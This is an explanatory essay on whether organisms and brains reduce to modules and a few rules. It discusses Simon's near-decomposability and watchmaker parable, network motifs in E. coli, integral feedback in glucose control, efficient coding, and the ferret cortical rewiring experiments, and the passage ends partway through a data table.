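# Whether organisms and brains reduce to modules and a few basic rules

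## What it means to reduce an organism or a brain to parts and rules

Systems-level reductionism is the assumption that a small set of functional parts, and a few rules governing them, can explain a whole organism or brain. Much of biology and neuroscience proceeds as if this were true. A geneticist who asks what a gene is for, or a neuroscientist who asks what a brain area does, usually assumes that the question has an answer and that enough such answers would explain the animal. Critics see no reason why evolution would have produced organisms that can be understood this way. Others break systems into parts as a working strategy and expect it to fail sometimes.

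A gene is a stretch of DNA, the molecule that carries inherited information from parents to offspring. Most genes hold the instructions for a particular protein or a piece of one. Proteins are large molecules that make up much of a cell and do most of its chemical work. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, according to *Gene*, a glossary entry from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). A mutation is a change in the DNA. Some mutations alter a protein or stop the cell from making it, and many have no visible effect. Natural selection is the process by which versions of genes that help their carriers leave more offspring become more common. In the brain, neurons are the cells that carry signals, and synapses are the junctions where one neuron influences another. Anatomists divide the cortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, into areas.

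### What a biologist learns by removing a part

The obvious way to find out what a part does is to remove it and see what goes wrong. Geneticists can do this by leaving a gene intact but blocking the cell from making its protein, or by altering the DNA so that the gene no longer works. *Beyond Mendelian Inheritance* describes zebrafish experiments in which Rossi and colleagues did both to the same gene. Blocking the protein gave the embryos severe blood vessel defects, but fish with the altered gene grew working vessels, survived and bred.

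The mutants were also resistant to the blocking reagent, which they should not have been if it harmed embryos in some general way, though zebrafish researchers did come to worry about toxic side effects. The mutants had developed by another route. Biologists have identified the alternative route in some animals. Mice without *Rpl22*, a gene for one component of the cell's protein-making machinery, make proteins normally. *Genetic compensation* explains that the missing protein normally inhibits a closely related gene, which becomes more active without that inhibition and makes up for the loss. Someone who looked only at how well these mice make proteins would wrongly conclude that *Rpl22* contributes nothing.

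The same conflict appears in the brain. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat did this with its own precise sequence of paw movements. When the researchers injected a drug that temporarily silences neurons into the motor cortex of five trained rats, performance collapsed. Yet in the laboratory's earlier work, rats that had permanently lost a much larger piece of motor cortex performed the skill well when tested five to ten days later. One rat that underwent both procedures failed under the drug but succeeded ten days after the surgery, with no practice in between.

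The team used songbirds to investigate why. In zebra finches, an area called Nif sends signals to another called HVC, which probably generates the timing of the song. Temporarily silencing Nif made an adult's song resemble a young bird's babbling, but birds that had lost Nif permanently sang normally when they resumed singing two days later. In four birds, HVC activity dropped sharply when Nif was destroyed on one side, then recovered over the following days along with the song. So the sudden loss of Nif had disrupted HVC, which could function without Nif after a period of adjustment. Otchy and colleagues call a circuit "permissive" if a behaviour needs its activity at that moment but gets no essential information from it, and "instructive" if it supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Nif seems to be permissive for the adult song.

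Permanent damage can also mislead biologists about what a brain area does, so its results are not necessarily more accurate than those of temporary silencing. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* notes that damage to one area can cause degeneration in others, and that an animal that recovers may have done so because another area compensated. In all these experiments, the biologist observes the rest of the system operating without the part at a particular time after its removal. To infer what the part does, the biologist has to assume something about how the system is organised.

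### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that an organism is reducible to its parts may mean any of the following:

- Organisms consist of physical matter and nothing else.
- They divide into modules, meaning groups of parts that interact strongly with one another and weakly with everything else.
- Each part has a function of its own.
- A few rules generate the behaviour of the whole.

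Hardly anyone now disputes that organisms are physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) treats this as the default position among biologists and philosophers, and treats vitalism, the belief that special non-physical forces govern living things, as mostly of historical interest. Researchers still disagree about the other items on the list.

A system can obey the laws of physics without having modules. For example, it has none if every element acts on every other with about equal strength. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) remarked that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems have weakly connected parts. He also thought that nature contains a great many of these systems, but that is an empirical claim that needs evidence.

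A module also doesn't need a function of its own. The rooms of a building are thermal modules because temperatures even out much faster within a room than between rooms, but no room has the function of warming the building. Similarly, a tightly connected patch of cortex might contribute to speech on one occasion and to finding the way home on another, depending on which other patches were active. Assigning a particular operation to a particular physical part is called localization. It is a further step after finding the part, and researchers often take it without noticing. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* describes the common expectation that an object someone sees must correspond to a circuit that codes for it, but reports that few robust mappings of this kind have been found.

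Even if localization succeeded completely and every human protein turned out to have exactly one job, the full account of the body might still be a catalogue of 20,000 entries with no general rule. Simon illustrates what a rule would add with the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, which is easy to describe because each number is the previous one plus 2. A pattern with no such regularity has no description shorter than itself, so one can only write it out in full. Whether a brain is more like the sequence or the patternless case is a separate question from whether its areas have specialised jobs.

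A system can also follow a simple rule without having specialised parts. A thin gas obeys a simple law relating pressure, volume and temperature, but none of its molecules has a function. So evidence that the cortex follows a general learning rule, if it exists, would not show that cortical areas are specialised, nor would evidence of specialised areas show that there is such a rule.

### Reducing things, methods and explanations

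Philosophers divide the subject differently, into categories that overlap with those in this list. Ontological reduction is the idea that each biological system is nothing but molecules and their interactions. Methodological reduction is the recommendation to study a system at the lowest level possible, typically by breaking it into pieces. Explanatory reduction is the idea that facts about the lower level are enough to explain the higher one. (The Stanford Encyclopedia classes this last kind as "epistemic" reduction, which also covers deducing one theory from another.) None of these straightforwardly entails the next. For example, someone can accept that a mouse is made of molecules and still think that studying molecules is a poor way to learn about its mating habits.

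It is quite common to accept methodological reduction but doubt explanatory reduction. Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, take this position on the search for engrams, the supposed physical traces of memories. They regard experiments on individual cells as indispensable, and they point out that a scientist can work as though reductionism were true without knowing whether it is. But they doubt that cells alone will explain memory, partly because the experiments depended from the start on knowledge from higher levels: psychologists and researchers who studied the hippocampus as a whole had to tell the cell biologists where to look. *The success-failure inversion in modern medicine*, which is about disease, also accepts methodological reduction but rejects explanatory reduction, and it accepts ontological reduction outright.

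Systems-level reductionism is the claim that parts and rules can explain an organism or a brain. The parts can be as large as brain areas, and the rules can apply to the whole cortex without involving proteins, so this is not quite the claim that molecules explain everything. *Causal Explanation from a Conceptual Engineering Perspective* argues that good explanations in biology often do not descend to a lower level. A systems-level reductionist can agree with that and still look for modules, so the argument does not count against the view.

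Simon held that "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist." He called a system complex if it has many parts that interact in a way that is not simple. The whole exceeds the sum of its parts only in the sense that its behavior is hard to work out, even from the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction, and not because it needs some extra ingredient. A decade later, the physicist Philip Anderson similarly argued in *More is different* that even if we can reduce everything to simple laws, we may not be able to reconstruct the universe from them.

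The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had its full wiring diagram for decades. The neurobiologist Kevin Mitchell, in The Biologist's *What are 'the laws of biology'?*, complains that experiments on single neurons and small circuits still left it unclear how they coordinate the worm's behaviour. Biologists had a list of the parts but lacked an account of how they were organised. Mitchell describes how researchers then applied control theory, the engineering theory of steering a system towards a desired state, to the whole diagram and correctly predicted which neurons the worm could lose and still move normally.

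### Near-decomposability

According to Simon, the parts of a system can be studied separately when the system is nearly decomposable, meaning that its subsystems interact weakly but not negligibly. His example is a building whose outside walls insulate perfectly. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the building.

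Simon describes this with a matrix, a square table whose entries give the rate at which heat flows between each pair of cubicles per degree of temperature difference. The smallest interesting case has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each, standing in a row in the order A1, A2, B1, B2. Each cubicle has a heat capacity of 1, so one unit of heat warms it by one degree. The conductance is 1 through the partition inside each room and 0.01 through the wall between A2 and B1.

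| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

The system is nearly decomposable because the large numbers are in two blocks along the diagonal, one for each room, and all the numbers outside the blocks are small or zero.

Within a room, heat leaving one cubicle enters the other, so one cools as the other warms, and the temperature difference between them shrinks at a rate of 2 × 1 = 2. Its time constant, the time it takes to shrink to about 37% of its starting value, is therefore 0.5. A room has a heat capacity of 2, so a flow through the shared wall changes each room's average temperature half as fast as it would change a single cubicle's temperature. The difference between the rooms' averages shrinks at a rate of 0.01 × (1/2 + 1/2) = 0.01, with a time constant of about 100.

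If the four cubicles start at 30, 20, 10 and 0 degrees, then by time 3 the cubicles in each room are about a tenth of a degree apart, while the room averages still differ by more than 19 degrees. By time 300 the rooms differ by about one degree. For nearly all of that period, one thermometer per room is enough to know almost exactly how warm each cubicle is.

Simon states the general result as two propositions. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each depends on the others only in an aggregate way, as room A depends on the average temperature of room B and hardly at all on how heat is distributed within B. *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) proves this result and shows that one can represent such a system as a set of independent subsystems plus a summary system with one variable for each subsystem.

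All of this depends on the gap between the large and the small coefficients. If the wall between the rooms conducts better, the approximation gets worse:

| Conductance between rooms | Time constant of the gap between rooms | Ratio to the 0.5 within a room | A2's distance from the building's average, as a share of A1's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 100 | about 200 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 10.5 | 21 | 90% |
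| 1 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 41% |

The last column shows how misleading a single thermometer would be after the quick differences have died away. A reading in A1 is a good guide to A2 when the conductance is 0.01, but a bad one when it is 1. At a conductance of 1, there is also no period when the rooms have settled but the building has not. The division into rooms no longer describes the system, which is now a row of four cubicles with identical partitions, so pairing A2 with B1 would make as much sense as pairing it with A1.

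There is no sharp point at which this happens, because how weak the links must be depends on how much error one will tolerate. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) works out how the accuracy depends on the strongest coupling between groups and on properties of the groups themselves. Modularity is therefore a matter of degree and can, in principle, be measured.

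Simon's best examples come from chemistry, where the bonds that hold a molecule together typically have around ten times the energy of the hydrogen bonds between molecules. Modules are harder to identify in brains. In most physical and biological systems, things that interact strongly also sit close together, so the subsystems are visible. But Simon noted that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and very specific interactions over long distances. A visibly distinct piece of brain tissue may therefore not be a module, and the cells that make up a module may be far apart. Simon also had to make an exception for the economy, in which consumption is strongly linked to nearly every other sector. An organism could easily have components that are linked as widely, and the blood supply is an obvious candidate.

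The physicist Walter Elsasser had raised the more basic objection that in a living cell, unlike a crystal, the fine structure of molecules does not average out, and that given enough time its influence spreads to every level of the cell's behaviour. Simon replied that one can separate the details that control slow development from those that control fast metabolism, so there was no need to despair of untangling the causes. His answer is fair only if cells are nearly decomposable, which is what Elsasser was denying. No theorem about matrices can settle whether they are, so someone has to measure the couplings.

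Simon acknowledged that if some important complex systems lack this modular structure, they may largely escape our observation and understanding, because following all their interactions would exceed our powers of memory and computation. So the world might be comprehensible because it is modular, or it might only seem modular because the modular parts are the ones people can comprehend. He declined to settle the matter, but an evolutionary argument about two watchmakers led him to think the first possibility was at least half the truth.

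## The case that living things are built from modules on recurring designs

In Simon's parable, the watchmakers Hora and Tempus both make excellent watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning with orders. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces, and he ends up losing his shop. Hora prospers because he builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When the phone interrupts him, he loses only his work on one small group of parts.

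Simon told this story to explain why systems with weakly connected parts are so common in nature. If a complicated thing arises step by step, and something can disrupt it at any step, versions with stable intermediate stages should appear much sooner than versions without them. This gives systems-level reductionists a reason to expect modules before they look at any organism. Their other main argument is that biologists who mapped the control circuits of cells kept finding the same few simple designs.

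### How much time stable subassemblies save

Suppose there is a 0.01 chance that the phone rings while a watchmaker is adding any one part. Simon estimated Hora's advantage by multiplying three ratios:

- Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), while Tempus has to complete one. This counts against Hora by a factor of 111.
- An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work on average and costs Hora about five, a ratio of 20.
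- Tempus gets through 1,000 parts without a call about 44 times in a million, since 0.99^1000 is about 0.000044. Hora gets through ten parts about nine times in ten. So Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly.

The product, 1/111 × 20 × 20,000, is about 3,600, which Simon gives as roughly 4,000.

One can also work out the answer exactly. Let p be the chance of an interruption and E(n) the average number of steps it takes to add n parts in a row, counting each attempt to add a part as one step. To get n in a row, the watchmaker first has to get n − 1 in a row and then take one more step. With probability p that step fails and the work starts again from nothing. So:

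E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + p × E(n)

Starting from E(0) = 0, this gives:

E(n) = ((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p

Tempus therefore needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora needs 10.57 steps for each assembly of ten, or about 1,170 for all 111. The ratio is just under 2,000, half of Simon's figure, mainly because he charged Hora five parts' work for every attempt, although most attempts succeed and take ten. His conclusion survives, but it is very sensitive to how often the phone rings:

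| Chance of interruption per part | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,052 | 1,111 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 million | 1,174 | about 2,000 |
| 0.02 | 30 billion | 1,243 | 24 million |

When calls are very rare, Tempus is slightly faster, because joining the subassemblies is extra work. Modules save time when interruptions are frequent relative to the length of the whole job.

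To apply this to evolution, Simon imagined parts drifting into a small space at a steady rate. Until the collection reaches a stable form, there is a constant chance that it disperses before the next part arrives. He admitted that the model is not very realistic and that nobody should take the figure of 4,000 seriously. But he thought it probably understates the advantage of modules, because a large unstable collection should be harder to complete than the model implies. The process requires no planner, because stable combinations last and can become parts of larger ones. Simon concluded that hierarchies "are the ones that have the time to evolve."

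Simon's other example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar trying combinations blindly would go through about half of the 100^10 possibilities, or 5 × 10^19. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, with about 50 tries for each and 500 in all. Simon suspected that the safe example exaggerates the benefit, since it treats every arrangement of the parts as equally likely, while the watchmakers add their parts in the right order.

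The saving depends on being able to test each dial separately. If the safe clicked only when both dials in a pair were right, the burglar would need about 25,000 tries, and if it clicked only when all five dials in a group were right, about ten billion. A click corresponds to a change in one part of an organism that helps the organism survive or reproduce while everything else stays the same. How often such changes are available depends on epistasis, the way one gene's effect depends on which versions of other genes are present. The safe shows how much evolution gains from separable parts, but Simon had to assume that the parts were separable.

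### Stability without modules

The watchmaker argument has a different gap. It requires stable intermediate stages, and Simon simply assumed that these would be subassemblies. The biologist Stuart Kauffman studied model networks in which every gene is on or off and responds to other genes by a simple rule. As Frozen Evolution's *Kauffman NK model* explains, an element with an AND rule turns on only if both its inputs are on, while one with an OR rule needs only one. Although Kauffman wired the networks at random, many settled into stable patterns of activity.

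A network of three genes illustrates the problem for Simon. Suppose each gene is on if at least two of the three were on a moment earlier. If all three are on and something switches one off, it comes back on at the next step. If all three are off and something switches one on, it goes off again at the next step. The network is stable, but it can't be divided into modules because every gene influences every gene equally. If evolution can pass through stable stages like this, a complex organism need not be a hierarchy of separable parts.

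Simon could reply that a lineage has to improve as well as remain stable, and that improving is easier if a change to one part leaves the others alone. Callebaut (2007), in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*, describes a simulation, inspired partly by Kauffman's work, in which nearly decomposable organisms soon became fitter than the others and displaced them. This seems like a good reply, but it weakens Simon's claim from "complex organisms must be modular" to "modular organisms tend to win", and whether they win depends on the conditions in which they compete.

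Even if Simon is right about how complex things arise, later evolution can make their parts depend on one another. Callebaut notes that the philosopher William Wimsatt doubted whether one can always divide an evolved system into the units that originally formed it. Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in animal cells, illustrate the difficulty. They descend from free-living bacteria and are still recognisable as parts, but most of the original bacterial genes have since moved to the cell's nucleus or disappeared, and mitochondria can no longer live alone.

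### The same circuits in different cells

Simon reached his conclusion by general reasoning, and the systems biologist Uri Alon reached a similar one from data on which genes control which others. He argues in his textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology* that a small set of circuit designs recurs throughout biology. John Wentworth found the book persuasive, as he explains in his *Book Review* (2019) of the second edition. He had once heard a biologist describe showing an engineer an electronic circuit that a computer had evolved by trial and error. The engineer refused to analyse it because nobody had designed it for humans to understand. Wentworth used to think that organisms and trained artificial neural networks were equally hopeless to understand, but he came to expect intelligible structure in both.

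Much of the evidence comes from the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which has about 4,500 proteins. About 300 of these are transcription factors, proteins that increase or reduce the activity of genes, often in response to conditions outside the cell. Because of them, *E. coli* makes the proteins for digesting lactose only when lactose is plentiful and glucose is scarce. *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli* (Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues, 2002) assembled the known connections between transcription factors and the genes they control into a network. Each node is an operon, a run of neighbouring genes that the cell copies together. A link from one node to another means that a transcription factor made from the first controls the second.

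Alon uses a version of the network with 424 nodes and 519 links. If each link ended at a random node, it would have a 1 in 424 chance of returning to the node where it started, so the expected number of self-regulating genes would be 519/424, or about 1.2, but the real network has 40. Alon also counts feed-forward loops, in which X controls Y and Z, and Y also controls Z. There are about 424³ ordered choices of X, Y and Z, and the chance of a particular link is about 519/424². A feed-forward loop needs three particular links, so the expected number is roughly (519/424)³, or 1.8. Alon's more careful estimate is 1.7, and the real network has 42.

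Scattering the links completely at random is a rather weak test, because real networks contain a few genes with very many links, and these create extra loops by themselves. Milo and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, used a better baseline. They shuffled the links while keeping the number entering and leaving each node the same, and called a pattern a motif if it was still significantly more common in the real network. They applied the test to several kinds of network:

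| Network | Nodes | Links | Feed-forward loops | Average after shuffling (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* genes | 424 | 519 | 40 | 7 ± 3 |
| Yeast genes | 685 | 1,052 | 70 | 11 ± 4 |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 252 | 509 | 125 | 90 ± 10 |
| An electronic logic chip | 20,717 | 34,204 | 413 | 10 ± 3 |

With the better baseline, *E. coli* still has about six times the expected number of feed-forward loops, down from about 25 times. Yeast is only distantly related to bacteria, and within each species the loops occur in unrelated sets of genes with different jobs, so they are probably not all copies of one ancestral circuit. In food webs, where the links show which species eat which, Milo and colleagues found fewer feed-forward loops than expected. They suggested that networks share motifs when they do similar work, as genes, neurons and logic chips do in processing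 information. However, the excess is much smaller among the worm's neurons than in *E. coli*, yeast or the chips.

The near-absence of longer feedback loops (such as X controlling Y and Y controlling X) in bacteria does not distinguish real networks from random ones, although Wentworth's review lists it as a difference. Shen-Orr and colleagues found that more than 80% of their shuffled networks had no such loops either.

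### What a feed-forward loop does

The case for the feed-forward loop is stronger because one can work out what it does, whereas a pattern known only to occur more often than expected might do nothing in particular. Suppose that X activates Y, and that Z needs both X and Y to switch on. When a signal switches X on, Y starts to accumulate, and Z stays off until there is enough Y. In the model that Shen-Orr and colleagues used, the amount of Y rises as 1 − e^(−t), where t is measured in protein lifetimes, and Z responds when Y reaches half its maximum, after about 0.69 lifetimes. A shorter signal has no effect on Z. When a longer signal ends, production of Z stops immediately because X is no longer there.

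The loop therefore responds only to persistent signals. A simple chain from X to Y to Z would also filter out brief signals, but it would be slow to switch off, since Z would stay on until enough Y had disappeared. Experiments on living *E. coli* fit the model. A loop of this kind controls the genes for using the sugar arabinose, which switch on about 20 minutes later than comparable genes without the loop and switch off without extra delay. Accidental pulses of the signal last about as long as the delay in switching on.

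However, the wiring narrows down a loop's function a great deal without fully determining it. If Z needs only X or Y, the loop does the reverse: Z switches on at once, and when X stops, the remaining Y keeps it going for a while. The genes for the bacterium's flagella, the filaments it swims with, behave roughly like this. A biologist who finds a feed-forward loop still has to discover how Z combines its inputs and whether each link activates or represses. Activating and repressing links can combine in eight ways, although Wentworth notes that two account for 80% of the loops in *E. coli*.

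It also isn't necessarily a module, since its three genes may have many links to the rest of the network. Shen-Orr and colleagues did find something closer to modules. Most of the *E. coli* network is built around six dense regions that are loosely connected to one another, and the operons within each region have related functions, such as coping when food runs out and growth stops. But the regions overlap somewhat, and different grouping rules give slightly different boundaries. To draw a readable map, the researchers had to show the most widely connected transcription factors several times, once in each structure they fed into. These regulators are the same kind of exception as consumption in Simon's economy.

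### Whether motifs need selection

Alon takes the abundance of motifs as a sign that evolution repeatedly arrived at useful circuits. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, objected that a network can differ from a shuffled one for other reasons. They placed 900 nodes on a grid and linked them at random, with nearby nodes more likely to be connected. This procedure favoured no particular circuit, yet the feed-forward loop was significantly over-represented, as were two other motifs that Milo and colleagues had reported in the worm's nervous system. Neighbouring neurons in the worm also tend to connect, so its motifs may simply result from where the cells are.

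This criticism is convincing for neurons but doesn't carry over to genes, because a transcription factor can reach targets anywhere in the cell's DNA. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues themselves considered a spatial baseline unsuitable for gene networks. For these, they instead grew example networks by adding nodes one at a time, where each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. By the standard test, feed-forward loops were too common when links ran from older nodes to newer ones and too rare when the direction was random. A biologist would have concluded that selection favoured the loop in the first case and opposed it in the second, although no selection had taken place.

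Stivala and Lomi (2020), in *Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models*, reanalysed the gene networks with a method that estimates several tendencies at once. These include the tendency of some genes to collect many links, and of a chain from X to Y to Z to gain a direct link from X to Z, forming a feed-forward loop. After allowing for the other tendencies, they found more feed-forward loops than expected in both *E. coli* and yeast, so the excess is probably real. Self-regulation was also more common than expected in *E. coli*, but not clearly so in yeast. Stivala and Lomi point out that what causes the excess of loops, and whether the loops have the functions biologists give them, are separate questions.

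Ordinary mutation could produce the loops without selection. Suppose a gene X controls itself and a target Z, and a copying error duplicates X. Each copy now controls itself, the other copy and Z. If a later mutation removes the link from the second copy back to the first, a feed-forward loop remains. A Dutch team simulated evolving gene networks to see whether loops would become common when selection did not favour them. Carl Zimmer describes the team's paper, *Feed Forward Loop Circuits as a Side Effect of Genome Evolution*, in *If our genes are wired like circuits*.

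If the loops arose that way, their abundance is poor evidence that evolution searches for good designs. It matters less for whether we can understand cells, because a loop that began as a copying accident still filters out short signals if Z needs both inputs, and selection may preserve it for that reason. A systems-level reductionist does not need evolution to have searched for good designs, as long as the circuits are few and biologists can work out what each one does.

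### Designs that a task requires

The most persuasive argument in Alon's book, as Wentworth presents it, is that only a few kinds of circuit can do certain difficult tasks reliably. An organism that performs such a task must therefore contain one of those circuits, however haphazardly it evolved. This argument doesn't depend on counting patterns.

An example is exact adaptation, in which the output of a system returns to the same level after any lasting change in its input. Engineers achieve this with integral feedback. Call the input u and the output y, and let z be an internal quantity that counteracts the input:

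y = u − z

dz/dt = k(y − y0)

Here y0 is the normal level of the output, and k is a positive number that sets how quickly z responds. The variable z rises when the output is too high, which pushes the output down, and falls when the output is too low. In effect, z is a running total of past errors, or their integral.

While u is constant, y changes at the same rate as z but in the opposite direction, so dy/dt = −k(y − y0). The gap between y and y0 shrinks to about 37% of its previous size in every period of length 1/k. Since u does not appear in this equation, the output returns to y0 whatever the input is. Changing k affects how fast the output returns but not the value it returns to.

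Suppose that y0 is 5, k is 0.1 per day, and the input has been steady at 8, so that z is 3. When the input jumps to 12 and stays there, the output jumps to 9. After ten days, z has risen to about 5.5 and the output has fallen to 6.5. After thirty days the output is 5.2, and it eventually settles at 5, with z at 7. A simpler circuit, in which z is always 0.6 times y, also gives an output of 5 when the input is 8, but its output settles at 7.5 when the input rises to 12.

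Wentworth describes how the body controls blood glucose in this way, keeping it at about 5 millimoles per litre over the long term even if someone starts eating or exercising more. Beta cells in the pancreas release insulin, which causes other cells to use more glucose. Beta cells slowly multiply when glucose is high and slowly die off when it is low, so the number of beta cells plays the role of z. (The real relationship is more complicated than subtraction.) The design has a weakness, because a mutant cell that misread glucose as high would keep multiplying and could take over the tissue. Beta cells protect against this by dying when glucose is extremely high. But a person whose glucose really is that high then loses beta cells, makes less insulin, and ends up with even higher glucose. Alon explains type 2 diabetes as this runaway process. Knowing the design helps to explain a disease,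 which is a better test of understanding than recognising a pattern.

Other features look wasteful but serve a purpose. The number of receptors on a cell varies by chance, and a simple detector with 20% more receptors would register a signal as 20% stronger. Some circuits avoid this error because each receptor both activates and deactivates the same messenger molecule. If R receptors activate it at a rate aR and deactivate it at a rate dR, R cancels out and the active share settles at a/(a + d), regardless of the number of receptors.

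In another case, researchers used a computer to search through biologically plausible ways for an embryo to lay out its body reliably. According to Wentworth, only a few small parts of the range they searched worked, and the solutions there all used a similar mechanism. This result is the strongest reply to the engineer who refused to analyse the evolved circuit, because it gives a reason why a random process would produce something intelligible. It applies only where the task is demanding and biologists already know what it is. A circuit can also be easy to recognise but hard to separate from its surroundings. The glucose circuit, for example, runs through the pancreas, the blood and cells all over the body.

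### Whether the understood circuits are typical

A textbook of circuits that biologists understand will make biology look understandable. Alon's book includes the glucose system because someone worked it out, and it leaves out systems that nobody has. The book could look much the same even if organisms contained a mixture of clear mechanisms and ones too tangled to understand.

On the other hand, Wentworth fairly points out that anything nobody understands looks like random noise, whether or not it has hidden structure, so failures don't prove that a system is unintelligible. But this also means that neither the successes nor the failures are a good sample. The motif counts are better in this respect, since Shen-Orr and colleagues searched the network for every possible pattern of three or four nodes instead of picking out circuits they liked. Their network, however, contained only the links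 that biologists had already discovered, and covered 116 of the roughly 300 transcription factors in *E. coli*. The main results survived when the researchers removed or rearranged a quarter of the connections at random. This suggests that the results are robust to scattered errors, but the missing links could still bias them, because simple connections are probably easier to discover than complicated ones.

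*Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) applies the idea to whole brains. It reviews work in several fields and argues that modularity is a basic principle of intelligence. The review repeats Simon's argument about stable units and adds that modules let selection improve one part without harming the rest. In one of its examples, the control of movement, circuits in the spinal cord produce reusable patterns of muscle activity, so the brain does not have to control every muscle separately. The cerebellum estimates the state of the body, the basal ganglia (a group of structures deep in the brain) estimate costs, and the cortex produces the activity that directs the lower centres.

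Salatiello also describes modules as typically specialised and able to work without relying on other modules. A wiring diagram can't establish either claim, because a module need not have its own function.

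## The case that the brain runs on a few general rules

Some theorists look for simplicity in the brain's rules instead of its parts. If one rule governs how every patch of cortex responds and changes, a short description could cover much of the brain, whether or not its areas have fixed jobs. The best-developed proposals are efficient coding for the senses, the common cortical algorithm for the cortex, and the free-energy principle, which is meant to cover everything a brain does.

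### Efficient coding

In 1961 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed that sensory neurons remove the predictable part of their input. A neuron can send only a limited range of distinguishable signals. Neighbouring points in a natural image usually belong to the same surface and so have similar brightness. A neuron that signalled the brightness of one point would therefore use most of its range to repeat what nearby neurons already signal.

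This idea predicts a neuron's receptive field, meaning the part of the image that affects the neuron and the direction and strength of each point's effect. Take a row of points whose brightness has a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours and 0.81 between points two apart. The best prediction of a point from its two neighbours is 0.497 times their sum, which is almost exactly their average. A neuron that subtracts the prediction transmits:

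centre − 0.497 × (left + right)

The variance of this signal is only about 0.105, so nearly 90% of the variation was predictable, and the neuron can use its whole range for the rest. The neuron's receptive field has an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround, like those of many retinal neurons.

In dim light the best strategy changes, because random noise swamps the small differences between neighbours. If noise with a variance of 1 affects each point independently, subtraction leaves a signal variance of 0.105 and a noise variance of about 1.5. Adding the three points together gives a signal variance of 8.2 and a noise variance of 3, which is a far better ratio. An efficient eye should therefore weaken its inhibitory surrounds as the light fades. Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs reported in 1982 that neurons in the fly's eye do this.

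Simon Laughlin had already obtained a more exact result in 1981. A neuron with a limited range of responses conveys the most information when it uses every response level equally often. So if 10% of the contrasts in an animal's surroundings fall below some value, the neuron's response to that value should be 10% of its maximum, and so on up the scale. Laughlin measured the contrasts in natural scenes, calculated the response curve this rule predicts, and found that it closely matched recordings from cells that receive signals from the fly's photoreceptors. The match is impressive because the scenes determine the curve's whole shape, so nothing could be adjusted to fit the neuron.

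Efficient coding is a weaker explanation further into the brain. The human primary visual cortex has about 200 million neurons, while each optic nerve has only about a million fibres, so the cortex can hardly be saving capacity. Barlow conceded in 2001 that he had overemphasised compression. In 1996, Olshausen and Field had suggested an alternative. They had a computer find a set of elements from which it could rebuild patches of natural images using only a few at a time. The elements came to resemble the receptive fields of neurons in the visual cortex, which respond to edges at particular orientations. But this rule minimises the number of active neurons, whereas Barlow's minimised repetition. If theorists may choose a new quantity to optimise for each stage of the brain, efficient coding is a less general rule than it seems.

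Efficiency also does not determine which information an animal needs. Even the retina, where the theory works best, has dozens of types of neuron, and Chen and Macosko (2026) note in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that individual types often perform their own computation. One type responds to upward motion, and image statistics alone are unlikely to explain why an animal has such a cell.

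### A common cortical algorithm

In the 1950s the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle lowered electrodes straight down through the part of the cat cortex that handles touch and found that the cells along each path tended to respond to the same kind of stimulation. He took these vertical columns of cells to be a basic unit of the cortex, and in 1978 he proposed that all cortical areas perform essentially the same operation on different inputs. On this view, the visual cortex handles vision because it receives signals from the eyes.

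Sharma, Angelucci and Sur at MIT tested this by rerouting signals from the eyes to the auditory cortex (*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, 2000). They operated on ferrets one day after birth, cutting off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the auditory cortex, and destroying one of the usual targets of fibres from the eye. The fibres grew into the auditory thalamus instead, and it passed visual signals on to the auditory cortex.

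In the adult animals, cells in the rewired auditory cortex responded to lines at particular orientations, and were as selective as cells in normal visual cortex. Cells that preferred similar orientations lay together, and in places the preferred orientation rotated around a point in a "pinwheel". The researchers also injected a tracer to see which other cells connected to a given spot:

| | Normal auditory cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal visual cortex |
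|---|---|---|---|
| Response to visual patterns | none detected | yes | yes |
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | – | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Patches of connected cells per injection | 4 | 12 | 12 |

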